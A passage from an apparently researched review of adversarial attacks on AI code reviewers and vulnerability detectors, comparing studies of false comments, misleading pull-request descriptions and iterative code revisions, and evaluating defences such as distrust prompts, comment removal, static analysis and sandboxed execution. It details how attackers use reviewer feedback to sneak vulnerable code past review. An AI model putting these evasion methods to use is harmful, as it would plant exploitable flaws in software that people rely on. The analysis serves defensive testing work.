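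The inequality doesn't determine how much of a prompt's benefit remains when the attacker adapts. The benefit is the difference between the attack's success rates with and without the prompt, and an adaptive attacker can raise both. A test with a fixed attack can therefore overstate the benefit, as in the invented example, where a 25-point reduction shrank to 5 points, or understate it, as happened with a detector called Vul-RAG.

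### Prompt defences outside code review

The starkest contrast between fixed and adaptive tests comes from work on other tasks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests worded to make a model give harmful help). Three of the defences change only the prompt. One marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to concentrate on it, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In a standard test of models that use tools on someone's behalf, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition with over 500 participants, people also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

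The third defence is a prompt that a computer search optimised to block harmful requests. Two adaptive methods got past it 96% and 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues noticed no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without these prompts.

The attackers in these tests had ample computing power because the aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. The results therefore don't rule out that a prompt could make an attack take ten times as much effort, which an operator might still value. The tasks also differ from code review, where a false comment misleads the model without diverting it from its job.

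### Two defensive prompts against revised comments

Wu and Nita-Rotaru ran the most direct test on code. They tested two defensive prompts against an attacker that revised its false comments after reading the detector's explanations. One prompt declares all comments untrusted, and the other first asks for a verdict from the code alone.

The code came from 125 programming tasks based on vulnerabilities that developers had fixed in real C and C++ projects. For each task, a model wrote a new function containing a null-pointer dereference, a flaw that usually crashes the program when it follows a reference that points to nothing. The function had to compile and pass the project's tests, if there were any, and a second model confirmed that the flaw was real. The attacker, a mid-sized open model, then wrote ten false comments for each function and could revise each one up to five times. The attack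 succeeded if any version changed the verdict to safe, so a detector had to withstand up to 60 attempts per flaw.

Of the four detectors, OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained to find vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG looks up records of similar past vulnerabilities and compares the function with them. VulTrial runs a mock trial in which copies of one model argue for and against the code being vulnerable, then decide.

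The table gives attack success rates. Before revision, the attacker used the comments it had written for the undefended detector, so they were not adapted to the defensive prompts.

| Defensive prompt | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before revision | 81.7% | 62.8% | 43.2% | 100.0% |
| Distrust comments, before revision | 67.0% | 70.8% | 17.1% | 86.7% |
| Code first, before revision | 51.3% | 65.5% | 24.3% | 90.5% |
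| None, after revision | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Distrust comments, after revision | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Code first, after revision | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |

On three of the four detectors, neither prompt made much difference once the attacker had revised the comments. With the distrust rule, OpenVul kept four more of its 115 correct detections than without it, VulTrial kept one more of its 105, and VulnLLM-R lost three more of its 113. A test that stopped before revision would have overstated the prompts' benefit. On OpenVul, the code-first procedure cut the attack success rate by 30 points before revision but by only 6 points afterward.

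Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that the detectors often cited the rule and called the comment untrusted, but still reached the wrong verdict. OpenVul and VulTrial later restated the comment's claim as an established fact in their reasoning. VulnLLM-R spent extra effort assessing whether the comment was justified and eventually accepted it. The rule may have encouraged this, because it lets a comment count as evidence if the code confirms it, and a model can wrongly conclude that it does. The code-first procedure has a similar weakness, since it allows the model to change its verdict if it finds a genuine mistake in its own analysis.

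### The exception

Wu and Nita-Rotaru conclude that prompts provide "limited robustness", which is fair for three of the detectors but understates the result for Vul-RAG. Without a defence, the revised attack succeeded on 106 of the 111 flaws Vul-RAG had found, compared with 47 under the distrust rule. Revising the attack raised its success rate by 52 points without the rule but only 25 with it. The rule's benefit therefore grew from 26 points to 53, and a test with fixed comments would have underestimated it.

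Across the four detectors, the distrust rule lowers the attacker's average success rate after revision from 96% to 82%. The drop comes from Vul-RAG, since the average for the other three detectors stays at 96%.

The paper doesn't explain the exception, but it describes how the undefended Vul-RAG failed. In about half of the successful attacks, the false comment changed which records the system looked up, so it no longer retrieved the one behind its original verdict. In the other half, the system still retrieved that record, but the comment changed the model's reasoning about it. A rule about what to trust could plausibly correct the reasoning but not the lookup. That would leave about 53 successes, close to the 47 with the distrust rule and the 54 with the code-first procedure. The match could be a coincidence, since the attacker could find new ways to fool the defended detector.

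The likely cause of the result seems to be the detector's design, which gives the model a specific past flaw to compare with the code. An unusually resistant model can't explain it, since Vul-RAG runs on GPT-4o-mini, the most easily swayed model in the framing study. If the design is the cause, the same rule might do little for a reviewer that only reads the code and gives its opinion.

The 42.3% is also provisional. The attacker read Vul-RAG's explanations but did not see the rule's wording, and it could change only comments. The test set contained no non-vulnerable code, so part of the benefit may come from flagging more functions, whether or not they are vulnerable.

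### How much do tailoring and repetition contribute?

Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tried a fixed comment stating, at the right line, that the reference was safe. It succeeded against 2.6% of the flaws that Vul-RAG had found, 6.3% for VulnLLM-R, 10.5% for OpenVul and 17.3% for VulTrial, or about 9% overall. Their own attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against every undefended detector, and they attribute the difference to tailoring.

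In this comparison, the adaptive attacker could both tailor its comments to the detector and make up to 60 attempts per flaw, while the fixed comment had one attempt. Another result partly separates these two advantages. Short, plain comments that the attacker wrote in answer to the detector's own reasoning succeeded 32% of the time on the first attempt. Tailoring therefore helps considerably even without repetition, though 32% is still far from 90%.

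Some of the rest may be luck. The number of flaws that VulTrial detected without any comment was 105 in the main experiment and 98 in the test of the fixed comment, so its verdicts apparently vary between runs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has only a 3% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one of 60 independent attempts succeeds is 84%. Attempts on the same function are not fully independent, so luck probably contributes less than this, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru did not review unchanged code 60 times to measure it.

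The same formula can make a prompt look less effective than it is. Suppose that a prompt halves the success rate of each attempt, from 10% to 5%. After 60 independent attempts, the attacker would succeed at least once 99.8% of the time without the prompt and 95.4% with it. The prompt would look almost useless, even though the attacker would need about twice as many attempts on average. Doubling the attempts is only a small nuisance for an attacker with a private copy of the detector, so the prompt does offer little protection in that setting. It would offer more against someone who has to make every attempt in public.

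### Do these results apply to current reviewers?

OpenVul and VulnLLM-R build on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The other two detectors run on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The attack's success rates against these four detectors are therefore poor estimates of how often it would succeed against a reviewer that uses a current model.

*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested a version of the comment attack on newer systems. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 reviewed pull requests that reintroduced 159 known vulnerabilities, and the attacker had five attempts at each. Each reviewer accepted only two of the changes (1.3%). In another part of the study, Sonnet 5 accepted ten of the same changes on first submission, when they had a neutral description and the attacker had received no feedback.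 The false comments may therefore have made Sonnet 5 more likely to reject the changes.

The low rate is probably due in part to newer models. But the reviewers could also run the code, which none of the four older detectors did, and they faced five attempts in one comment style instead of up to 60 in ten styles. The result is good reason not to expect comments alone to succeed more than 90% of the time against a current reviewer. It is weaker evidence about the distrust rule, which Gong and colleagues did not test.

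### Many private attempts and one public review

False descriptions worked better than comments in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues. The researchers reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities into private copies of 20 projects, which used either Claude Code or CodeRabbit as their reviewer. With a plain description, the two products together rejected 29 of the 33 changes. CodeRabbit accepted three changes because of a bug in the product, and it rejected all three when the researchers simulated a fix.

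Fixed templates barely helped the attacker. The researchers tried eight combinations of templates on each vulnerability, for a total of 264 tests, and only one combination turned a rejection into an acceptance. The same change failed all five repeat reviews. In another case, Claude Code accepted a change with a plain description but rejected it with a misleading one, because the misleading description claimed to add a protection that the code removed.

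A model that wrote arguments specific to each change did much better. The reviewers accepted 15 of the 33 changes with its first descriptions, and 32 after it revised the rejected ones in response to the reviews. All 17 attacks on Claude Code succeeded within four revisions, while some on CodeRabbit took up to ten. The only change that never got through let an attacker run arbitrary code through a function well known to be dangerous, which CodeRabbit flagged every time, whatever the description said.

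The attacker can practise in private many times, while the project reviews only the final version. This practice helps only if the attacker finds a version that the reviewer is more likely to accept. If the reviewer accepts a given change with probability p, resubmitting the same text in private will eventually produce an acceptance, but the chance of passing the project's own review is still p.

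Alexopoulos and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they resubmitted each of the 29 rejected plain changes ten times. Claude Code accepted 4% of these submissions and CodeRabbit 8%. If every change had been equally likely to be accepted, 36% of the changes sent to Claude Code and 59% of those sent to CodeRabbit would have got through at least once in ten reviews. Only two of Claude Code's 16 and two of CodeRabbit's 13 did. Most changes had almost no chance, and the acceptances came from a few borderline cases.

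The second check used the 17 changes that the reviewers had rejected with a first description but accepted with a revised one. For each change, the attacking model wrote ten new descriptions without seeing any reviews. At least one description passed for seven of the 17 changes, so writing more drafts does help, but none of the accepted descriptions passed all five repeat reviews. Revision had succeeded on all 17, though the comparison slightly favours it because the check left out the one change where revision had failed.

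Revised descriptions were also more dependable. When the researchers had the accepted versions reviewed five more times, Claude Code accepted them in 76% of reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%. At those rates, about 23 of the 33 changes would pass a single new review, a better estimate of real-world success than 32. An attacker could raise that number by revising until a version passed several private reviews in a row.

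These attacks were run against the projects' own review settings, with no added rule to distrust descriptions. Copilot had caught all 12 of the cases it previously missed when told to ignore the description, but those descriptions weren't changed to get around the instruction. Nobody seems to have tested such an instruction on a review product against descriptions that an attacker had revised to defeat it.

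### Would it help to keep the prompt secret?

An attacker can test an attack most accurately on a copy of the target's reviewer and prompt. Open-source projects often publish their review settings, which makes the setup easy to copy. A company could keep its defensive prompt private, but attacks developed on one system often work on another.

Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, optimised short strings on a small open model and inserted them into C and C++ code in ways meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. They then tested the same strings on other models. Of the flaws each model had previously caught, GPT-4o missed 87% under at least one of five kinds of insertion, and the newer GPT-5-mini missed 44%. In one comparison, random strings in comments succeeded 13.2% of the time and optimised ones 91.5%. The study did not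 include a defensive prompt, so it only suggests that keeping one secret would be weak protection. GPT-5-mini's result also suggests that a better model reduces the problem without removing it.

### What explanations reveal

Attackers can use a reviewer's explanation of its verdict to work out what to change. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoTDeceptor* that this makes visible reasoning a weakness. They used detectors' reasoning to repeatedly revise how they disguised vulnerable code. They report that the disguised code evaded DeepSeek-R1 in 14 of 15 vulnerability categories and GPT-5 in 10. An earlier method evaded DeepSeek-R1 in two.

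Some of those successes required no disguise, because DeepSeek-R1 had already missed the flaw in the original code in two categories, the same two in which the earlier method succeeded. Counting only the flaws that the detector had caught, the new method evaded DeepSeek-R1 in 12 of 13 categories and the earlier one in none. On the same basis, the new method evaded GPT-5 in 9 of 14. The advantage over the earlier method is real, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the disguises occasionally changed what the code did, so some of the disguised code may no longer have contained the original flaw. They also didn't run the attack with the reasoning hidden, so their results don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

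Gong and colleagues made that comparison with an attacker that revised the code itself. Sonnet 5 accepted 19 of the 159 vulnerable changes when the attacker saw only the verdict, 25 when it also saw which lines the reviewer had flagged, and 33 when it received the full explanation. The 33 included all 19 accepted with the verdict alone, and the increase of 14 is too large to attribute to chance.

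Hiding explanations would therefore have prevented 14 of the 33 successful attacks, but it would also hurt honest contributors. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which coding assistants fixed 21% of their rejected patches when given an explanation and 8% when given only the verdict. Hiding explanations would also do little against an attacker with a private copy of the reviewer, who can read all of the copy's output.

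### When the attacker revises the code

A rule to distrust comments and descriptions can't help if the attacker changes only the code. In the attack Gong and colleagues tested, the attacker fixed the problem the reviewer had pointed out but kept the vulnerability exploitable in some other way. After each revision, a separate system ran an exploit to confirm that the flaw was still there.

| Attack, up to five attempts | Accepted by Sonnet 5 | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
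|---|---|---|
| Revised code | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| Revised descriptions | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Fixed descriptions in five styles | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Revised comments | 1.3% | 1.3% |

These percentages are shares of all 159 changes, including the ten that Sonnet 5 accepted before the attacker had any feedback. Without those ten, the attack success rate for revised code is about 15%, far below the rates for the older detectors. Sonnet 5 accepted more of the changes, 44.0%, when the attacker could combine revisions to the code and description with replies to the reviewer.

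Gong and colleagues then tested two stricter review prompts on the 33 changes that had got past Sonnet 5, again giving the attacker five rounds and full feedback. The prompt that told the reviewer to inspect the whole change again in every round stopped 22 of the 33 attacks. The prompt that told it to check whether a revision removed the underlying security violation stopped 23. Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model, stopped 18 with the ordinary prompt.

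The second prompt also held up well against revision. It had stopped 26 attacks after the first round, and the attacker recovered only three more over the next four rounds. One reason may be that the prompt has the reviewer test the code, such as by running it with a hostile input, and a persuasive revision doesn't make that input harmless. The prompt can still lead the reviewer to check for the wrong flaw. In one library, the reviewer checked whether input could tamper with shared objects and approved the change, but the flaw was endless recursion that crashed the program.

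These figures overstate how much the stricter prompts helped. As in the Copilot retest, the researchers used only cases that the ordinary prompt had missed and did not rerun that prompt on them, so some of the attacks would probably have failed without a new prompt. The study gives conflicting evidence about how many. When the attacker could also reply to the reviewer, it failed on 16 of the 33 changes that had passed before, although an extra option should not have hurt it. But every change that passed when the attacker saw only the verdict also passed when it saw the full explanation, which suggests much less variation between runs. If a second run of the ordinary prompt had stopped 16 attacks, the better of the two stricter prompts would have stopped only seven more.

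Neither prompt led the reviewer to reject any of the 33 genuine repairs for the same vulnerabilities. This is better evidence about false alarms than most tests of defensive prompts provide, but with only 33 cases, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 9%. A repair that removes a known vulnerability is also probably easier to approve than an ordinary change to sensitive code.

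### What a fair test must include

The basic test compares two reviewers that differ only in the defensive prompt. The same attacker should face both, on the same code and with the same number of attempts. It should know the wording of the prompt and get the feedback a real attacker could get. Its first attempt should be the fixed attack, so that it never does worse than an attacker who doesn't adapt. The results should give the success rate after every attempt, because the final rate can be near 100% for both reviewers even if the defensive prompt doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs.

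The test also has to measure how often an attack would succeed by chance. To do this, researchers need to have the model review each unchanged submission as many times as the attacker gets to revise it, and review every successful attack again. If they pick their cases from an earlier run, they also need to repeat the ordinary prompt on those cases.

The same reviewers also need to be tested on sound code, to show whether they have become better at telling it from flawed code or just more likely to flag everything. Some of the sound code should include honest comments about protections elsewhere in the project, since a distrust rule is most likely to make the reviewer disregard those. If the attacker can change the code, someone must confirm that the flaw is still there after each revision. Otherwise, a reviewer that correctly approves code whose flaw has been fixed would be counted as having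 missed it.

Tests also need more than one type of attack, because a prompt that guards against false comments doesn't address attacks that change the code itself. Sun and colleagues propose a suitable measure, "complete resistance", which is the share of correctly detected flaws that a detector still catches under every attack in the test. It was 13% for GPT-4o and 56% for GPT-5-mini. The figure can only stay the same or fall as researchers add attacks, so it applies only to the set of attacks tested.

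The two adaptive tests of defensive prompts on code each meet some of these requirements.

| Requirement | Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker revises against the defended reviewer | Yes, up to 60 attempts | Yes, up to 5 attempts |
| Fair comparison with the ordinary prompt | Yes | No, not repeated on the selected cases |
| Repeated reviews to measure luck | No | No |
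| Sound code under the defensive prompt | No | Yes, 33 genuine repairs |
| Flaw confirmed in the attacked code | Yes, by a model, before adding comments | Yes, by running an exploit |
| Current models | No | Yes |

Some of the gaps would be cheap to close. Gong and colleagues report that their whole study cost $4,277, including about $12 for the ordinary reviews of the 33 selected changes.

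## What protects better than a prompt, and at what cost?

A defensive prompt leaves the deceptive text in the model's input and asks the model to resist it. The alternatives keep that text out of some or all of the review, or add evidence that doesn't depend on the attacker's claims, such as the result of running the code. Some of them work much better than a prompt. They take extra computation, and several also remove useful honest information. Researchers have measured the benefits far more often than the harm from losing that information.

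### Analysing the code separately

Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested a code-first prompt that instructs a detector to judge the code before the comments, but the comments are already in its input. Another of their defences starts with a separate call, in which the detector analyses a copy of the code without comments. The detector then receives the full code along with that analysis, and may change the verdict only if it finds a genuine mistake.

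The table gives attack success rates with this defence. Without any defence, the revised comments succeeded more than 90% of the time against every detector.

| Separate code-only analysis | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacker revises | 18.3% | 0.0% | 35.1% | 60.0% |
| After the attacker revises | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

The defence stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R and roughly halved the attacker's success against OpenVul. Revision still raised the number of successful attacks on OpenVul from 21 to 57 out of 115. On Vul-RAG, the separate analysis did no better than the rule to distrust comments, which needs no extra call and left the attacker with a 42.3% success rate. On VulTrial, it made almost no difference in the end.

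The results differ because some detectors have later stages that can overturn the first analysis. VulTrial feeds the analysis into its mock trial, where one copy of the model defends the code and can cite the false comment, and the other participants may then reject the analysis. Vul-RAG looks up past vulnerabilities again after the first analysis, and the new records can outweigh it. In both systems, the comment doesn't affect the first analysis but can still affect whether it is overturned.

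A rate of zero, before and after revision, suggests that VulnLLM-R keeps its first verdict regardless of the comments. If so, an honest comment can't change the verdict either, and the defence has the same effect as removing all comments. A test on sound code whose safety depends on a true comment would show whether this is true. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested only vulnerable programs and report no false-positive rate for any of their defences.

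### Removing comments

Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tested a filter that runs before the detector reads the function. A separate language model checks whether the visible code is enough to verify each comment, and the filter deletes the comments that fail. With the filter, the evasion rate was between 0.4% and 2.8%, depending on which detector the attacker had written the comments for.

These figures look far better than 49.6%, but they come from an easier test. The attacker prepared the comments against detectors without the filter and never revised them in response to it. An adaptive attacker could also target the filter, which is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text. Wu and Nita-Rotaru cite earlier work in which defences of this kind became much weaker once attackers optimised against them.

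The evasion rate and the attack success rate may also measure different things. The researchers gave the filter the strongest comment in each of ten styles, so the 2.8% is probably the share of comments that got past it, whereas an attack succeeds if any of the ten works. If every flaw had ten comments, the share of flaws with at least one comment that got past the filter could be between about 3% and 28%. Not all of those comments would then deceive the detector.

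The filter can delete honest comments about things outside the visible code, such as a true statement that every caller has already checked a value. These are often the most informative comments, because a comment that the code can confirm tells a careful reader little that is new. Without them, the detector may raise a false alarm about a missing check that isn't needed. The test included no sound code, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

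Deleting every comment is simpler and leaves no filter to deceive. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected this option because earlier research had found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. Thornton tested it on four of the commercial models from his main experiment, using the same kinds of false comment. He tested two other defences in the same way. One reviews each program twice, with and without comments, and reports any flaw that either review finds. The other searches the comments for suspicious wording, using about 30 fixed rules, and adds a warning to the prompt.

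| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | Perplexity Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| Comments removed | 96.9% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Reviewed with and without comments | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Warning about suspicious comments | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 93.8% |

Removing the comments lowered DeepSeek's detection rate by 4 points. Thornton concludes that the deletion removes context that weaker models depend on, and he advises against it. That is plausible, but this result supports it only weakly. The comments were false, and DeepSeek had happened to detect more flaws with them than without. That difference was not statistically significant, and deleting the comments merely reversed it. The false comments may have helped by naming the danger they denied, or by supplying a keyword that the scoring program counted.

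The smaller gains in the table are also unreliable. The undefended rate covers one kind of false comment on all 100 programs, while each defended rate covers several kinds, some of which existed only for the first 30 programs, where detection was already higher than on the rest. For example, Thornton reports that the warning recovered none of the 57 flaws the models had missed, yet the average detection rate was over 2 points higher with it. These results can't both be true of the same cases. The count of 57 is also puzzling, since the undefended rates of these four models imply fewer than 30 misses.

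Regardless of these figures, reviewing each program twice prevents a false comment from cancelling a finding made by a review that never received it. In VulTrial, later stages undid the separate analysis, but this method has no such stages. It does raise more false alarms. If each review wrongly flags 20% of sound programs, the two together will flag between 20% and 40%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Thornton didn't measure false alarms for any of his defences.

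He also tested a prompt that told models to treat all comments as untrusted, which left the comments in place and needed no extra call. Five commercial models lost 14 detections to false comments with the ordinary prompt, but only 4 with this one. Prescribing a procedure for tracing data through the program reduced the losses only to 10. Some of the 14 were probably ordinary variation, since the same models also gained 13 detections with the false comments. Even so, there is little reason to accept the drawbacks of deleting comments when the false ones are fixed and this weak.

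### Removing descriptions as well

The case for removing the attacker's text is stronger when the attack works. Alexopoulos and colleagues took the 32 vulnerable changes that Claude Code or CodeRabbit had accepted when they came with a persuasive description, and removed the attacker's text in stages. The table counts the changes that the reviewer failed to reject, including a few with unclear verdicts.

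| Text left for the reviewer | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Description, commit message and comments | 17 | 15 |
| Commit message and comments | 5 | 11 |
| Comments only | 1 | 4 |
| Commit message only | 1 | 4 |
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Plain text with no persuasion | 1 | 3 |

With all the text removed, the reviewers still accepted four changes, the same four they had accepted with plain text. Three passed because of the bug in CodeRabbit, and the fourth reintroduced a vulnerability that affects only a setup the software's developers don't recommend. Misleading text had therefore caused 28 acceptances, and removing it restored the rejection in every case.

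Chance explains only a small part of this. Judging by the repeat reviews of the accepted changes, about 9 of the 32 would have failed a second review even with their text intact.

Removing only some of the text was less dependable. Deleting the description alone stopped 12 of the 17 attacks on Claude Code but only 4 of the 15 on CodeRabbit. For CodeRabbit, one change got through when only the comments remained, and a different one got through when only the commit message remained. If an operator removes only the description, an attacker can put the same argument in the comments or commit message.

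Alexopoulos and colleagues didn't let the attacker revise its changes against a reviewer that receives no descriptions. Rewording a description can't affect such a reviewer, which is a firmer guarantee than any prompt can give. But the attacker could still revise the code, which was the most successful single method in the tests by Gong and colleagues.

The researchers also tried removal only on vulnerable changes, so its effect on honest contributors is unknown. A reviewer that isn't given the contributor's reason for deleting a check may reject a sound deletion. Without the text, the reviewer also loses a sign of deception, since a description that contradicts the code can reveal the attack. To keep that sign, the security review could run without the text while a second reviewer, with no power to approve, compares the text with the code. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

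Alexopoulos and colleagues also suggest that projects could switch off automated security review for contributors they don't trust, because an approval may create false confidence. That seems too drastic if projects can remove the text, since the same reviewers rejected most of the vulnerable changes when the description was plain.

### Adding a static analyser's findings

Conventional static analysers ignore comments, except for special markers that switch off a warning, so a false explanation in a comment does not change their findings. Thornton ran such tools first, then put their findings into the model's prompt and asked it to verify whether each was real. The four models then detected 96.9% of the flaws on average, the highest rate of any defence he tried. He recommends this method first, partly because it needs only one call to the model.

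Thornton's test heavily favoured this combination, however. He had confirmed in advance that conventional tools could detect the flaw in every program, so the analyser alone should have found all 100. Models given its findings still missed about 3%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the combination finds flaws that the analyser misses, and finding those is the main reason to use a model. The keyword scoring may also have inflated the result, because an analyser finding that names the flaw gives the model the keyword.

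Analysers are sometimes wrong, and in Liu and Gao's tests, false assurances that a check existed did far more harm than false warnings. The false assurances were plainly wrong. One cited a line as the place where the program checks a value, but that line only returned an error code.

DeepSeek's chat model disputed false warnings in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. It often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on to another part of the function. When Liu and Gao asked the same model, in a separate call, to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings, so a lack of ability wasn't the main reason it had failed to dispute the assurances. It wrongly refuted only 2% of the true assurances.

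Liu and Gao turned this check into a defence. One call examines every note, and the reviewer then receives the confirmed notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. On functions they had not used before, DeepSeek's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. They had set this hypothesis before running the test, so the result is better evidence than the earlier result for the prompt, which looked good on their first set and then failed. The rate for a second model, Alibaba's qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

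The extra step doubles the number of calls, although the checking call is short. Simpler versions did worse. Deleting the refuted claims without mentioning them gained about half as much in development tests. Printing the cited line of code beside each claim didn't help, even where that line plainly contradicted the claim. Leaving out all assurances gave no protection and lowered detection by 10 points when the assurances would have been true. As with comments, statements that can mislead a model often also help it.

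The same checking call refuted 45% of the true warnings. Letting a model discard an analyser's warnings on its own is therefore risky, since real findings could disappear with the false alarms. Showing developers both sets of findings avoids this but leaves them with the analyser's false alarms, which Liu and Gao describe as a main reason developers avoid such tools.

True notes also had little benefit. A full set changed accuracy by only 2 points, and the real effect could have been zero. Thornton's findings may have helped more because they named the flaw and its line, whereas these notes listed up to twelve operations in a function without identifying which ones mattered. Liu and Gao generated the notes with their own analyser for single C and C++ functions, so reports from commercial tools may have different effects.

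A reviewer can also produce bad evidence with its own tools. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe an attack on CodeRabbit in which the reviewer searched the file for a protective function and found its name in a comment. The tool worked as intended, but a text search doesn't show whether the matching text ever runs.

### Running the code

None of these defences addresses a familiar pattern attack. The altered routine needs no false comment or description, and it is valid code that breaks no general rule, so an analyser may not flag it. Running the routine is the most direct remedy, because the computer follows the code as written.

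This is easier than it sounds because Bernstein and colleagues' definition of the attack requires the altered routine to receive an input written into the program and to return the same result every time. Otherwise, the attacker couldn't be sure which branch the program would take. In the altered vowel test, the branch depends on the call `is_vowel("u")`. Running that one call returns `False`, which shows that the program will skip the branch. The reviewer doesn't have to guess which input would reveal the change, because the attacker has already written it into the code.

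The reviewer has to run the routine and compare the result with its own reading of the code. Running the project's existing tests would not be enough, because they pass whether or not the model has misread the program.

Symbolic execution is a related method that treats each input as an unknown rather than a particular value, and works out which conditions would lead the program down each path. For the vowel test, it would derive the full set of letters that return true, and "u" would not be among them. The difficulty is that the number of paths can double with every branch, so a program with 20 independent branches has more than a million paths.

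Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that symbolic execution and ordinary execution can both reveal what code really does, but doubt that operators will use them. Symbolic execution takes a lot of computation on large programs. Ordinary execution needs a working environment, valid inputs and often extra code to reach the relevant lines. Many systems analyse fragments that can't run, and running untrusted code can be dangerous. They argue that checking every judgement this way would return the operator to conventional program analysis, with the effort and complexity that language models were meant to avoid.

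The objection about scale has weakened for code review. Gong and colleagues used reviewers that could run code, at about 36 cents per ordinary review. That is affordable for a project that receives a few changes a day, but could still be too expensive for someone who summarises millions of web pages.

Incomplete code is a serious obstacle to running it in general, but a smaller one here because the familiar routines are self-contained. The attacker's search also has to run each altered version to confirm that its result has changed, so a reviewer can usually run it too without building the rest of the project. Incomplete code is still a serious obstacle for decompiled malware and for routines that depend on missing parts of a program.

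An operator can run the code more safely in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to passwords, private files or the network. This takes work to set up, and a mistake in the isolation could expose the reviewer's own systems. In their tests, Alexopoulos and colleagues refused every request by Claude Code to run code or install packages, so their results describe a reviewer that could only read and search. One that could also run the changes might have resisted some of the false descriptions.

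Getting the reviewer to run the right call is harder. A model affected by abstraction bias has no reason to test a routine that looks familiar. A warning may not change that, since the one Bernstein and colleagues tried did not make models read altered routines more accurately.

A fixed rule could make this decision instead of the model. A conventional program could find every call that has constant inputs and determines which branch runs, execute it in the sandbox and give the model the result. The program would also execute such calls in sound code, but this would only add time. Nobody seems to have published a test of this rule, or of any agent that can run code, against familiar pattern attacks with and without execution.

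An attacker who expected the rule could make the result depend on something that exists only in the real environment. The rule would then not cover the call, but the deception would also be harder to control. Bernstein and colleagues expect other variants to spread the deceptive logic over several parts of a program, making it harder for symbolic tools to find.

Running the code also doesn't always expose a false comment. Suppose a function crashes when it receives an empty reference, and a comment claims that no caller ever passes one. Running the function confirms the crash but doesn't show what its callers pass. To test the claim, the reviewer needs the rest of the program and a way to reach the function through it, but the result of such a test is strong evidence.

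### The defences compared

| Defence | Deception it addresses | Main cost | Tested against an adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate code-only analysis | False comments | An extra call; effect on sound code unmeasured | Yes; final attack success from 0.0% to 96.2%, depending on the detector |
| Filter for unverifiable comments | False comments | An extra call; deletes honest statements about code elsewhere | No, only against comments prepared earlier |
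| Removing all comments | False comments | Loses honest context; DeepSeek detected 4 points fewer flaws | No |
| Reviewing with and without comments | False comments | Two reviews; probably more false alarms | No |
| Removing description, commit message and comments | False metadata and comments | Loses the contributor's reasons; effect on honest changes unmeasured | Not with revision against the removal; stopped all 28 attacks that had depended on the text |
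| Adding a static analyser's findings | Flaws that the model misses, with or without false comments | Running the analyser; model may trust its errors | No |
| Checking the analyser's claims in a separate call | False assurances in the analyser's report | Twice as many calls | No |
| Running calls with fixed inputs | Familiar pattern attacks | A sandbox and a rule for choosing the calls | No published test |
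| Symbolic execution | Familiar pattern attacks | Heavy computation on large programs | No published test |
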